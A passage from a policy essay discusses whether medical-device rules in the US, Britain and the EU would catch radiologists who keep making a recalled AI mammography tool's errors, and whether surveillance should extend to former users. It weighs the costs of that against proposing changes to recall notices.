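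In the United States, the April cancer could meet the legal test, because the tool may have been a factor in a life-threatening delay. But the manufacturer and the FDA will hear about the case only if someone suspects that the tool played a part. Staff who review the case a year later will find that the tool had been off for a month when the radiologist read the mammogram, so they will probably record an ordinary reading error in the hospital's quality files without mentioning the tool.

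The tool gave no results in April, so it gave no erroneous result under the British rules, and it didn't malfunction. The best remaining argument is that the radiologist's altered judgement is a side-effect of using the tool. The British definition gives this reading some support because it includes side-effects that harm "patient management" as well as those that directly harm a patient's health. But "side-effect" normally means an unwanted effect of a treatment on a patient, and a manufacturer could reasonably object that a doctor's habit doesn't qualify. The same argument is available under the EU rules, which also cover undesirable side-effects.

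The AI Act would make little difference even if it already applied to the tool, because for medical devices it leaves most reporting of harm to health to the Medical Device Regulation.

Surveillance could even make the recall look completely successful. The invented error rates used earlier for mammograms showing calcified arteries were 30% with the tool, 12% after it was withdrawn and 6% for radiologists who never had it. At those rates, withdrawal would reduce the extra false alarms, compared with radiologists who never had the tool, from 240 to 60 per 1,000 such mammograms. None of the remaining 60 would normally appear in the manufacturer's data. In Britain, the manufacturer must send the MHRA evidence that its corrective action worked. It could truthfully report that every copy had been switched off and that it knew of no new incidents.

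### Whether surveillance should extend to former users

Neither the FDA's 2025 request nor the British regulations cover whether clinicians keep making an AI tool's errors after it is withdrawn. The arguments below mostly extend positions that regulators and researchers have taken on related issues.

Part of the case for extending surveillance comes from the MHRA, which tells manufacturers not to stop when the legal period ends, because new problems can appear for as long as a device might remain in use. It will also consider consulting on broader requirements, in proportion to a device's risk. The MHRA has in mind devices such as old scanners and implants that people use for longer than the manufacturer planned. But if the aim is to monitor a risk for as long as it lasts, the same reasoning applies to errors that clinicians keep making after a device is withdrawn. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues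 also distinguish between assisted and unaided performance, which is another reason not to rely only on data from the period of use.

Manufacturers are also well placed to bring hospitals together for a comparison. In the United States, they already have to give the FDA a list of every customer that received a recalled device.

Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies, argues for more monitoring after sale in exchange for a lighter burden on those companies before sale. It says monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted from tests before sale. Its proposals check a device's output, for example by testing it every night, so they wouldn't detect errors that clinicians keep making after the device is withdrawn.

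The best reason not to extend surveillance yet is that nobody has shown that practising clinicians retain a tool's errors for weeks or months. The British rules require surveillance to be proportionate to a device's risk, and years of compulsory follow-up would be hard to justify on this evidence. Surveillance might provide better evidence, but a few well-designed studies could do so at much lower cost.

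Cost and access to data would also be problems. Once a hospital stops using a tool, the manufacturer may have no contract with it and no connection to its systems, and some manufacturers will have gone out of business. To study former users, the manufacturer would need records of individual doctors' decisions, with diagnoses from an independent source. Hospitals and doctors might not want to share these records with a company that has an interest in blaming the doctor.

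Even with full access, regulators usually couldn't tell from an individual case whether the tool had caused the error. In the example above, half of the former users' false alarms would have happened without the tool. Requiring reports of every such error would overwhelm regulators with cases they couldn't interpret. Only a comparison between groups could separate the tool's effect from errors that would have happened anyway, so incident reporting is the wrong method for this problem, however broadly the law defines an incident.

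Finally, one could argue that hospital quality assurance and professional training should deal with unaided decisions. Existing law broadly divides responsibility this way, although it wasn't designed to address retained errors. Innolitics quotes the FDA's position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", and a radiologist reading unaided isn't using one. The AI Act likewise makes hospitals responsible for choosing and training the people who oversee a tool. Hospitals can also retrain their staff, which a manufacturer cannot. But after a recall, they would still depend on the manufacturer to tell them what the error was.

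A modest change to recall notices would fit this division better than compulsory surveillance of former users. In the notice, the manufacturer would describe which cases the tool got wrong and in which direction. It would also ask the hospital to pass this on to everyone who had used the tool, and to keep the tool's logs long enough to check later decisions. In Britain, this might not need new legislation, because manufacturers must already state in the notice what users should do, and they normally have to show the MHRA a draft first. In the United States, a separate letter might work better, since the FDA's guidelines call for short notices with nothing that distracts from the recall.

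Such a notice is untested, but it would let hospitals look for the problem themselves. It would not cover tools that go out of use without a recall.
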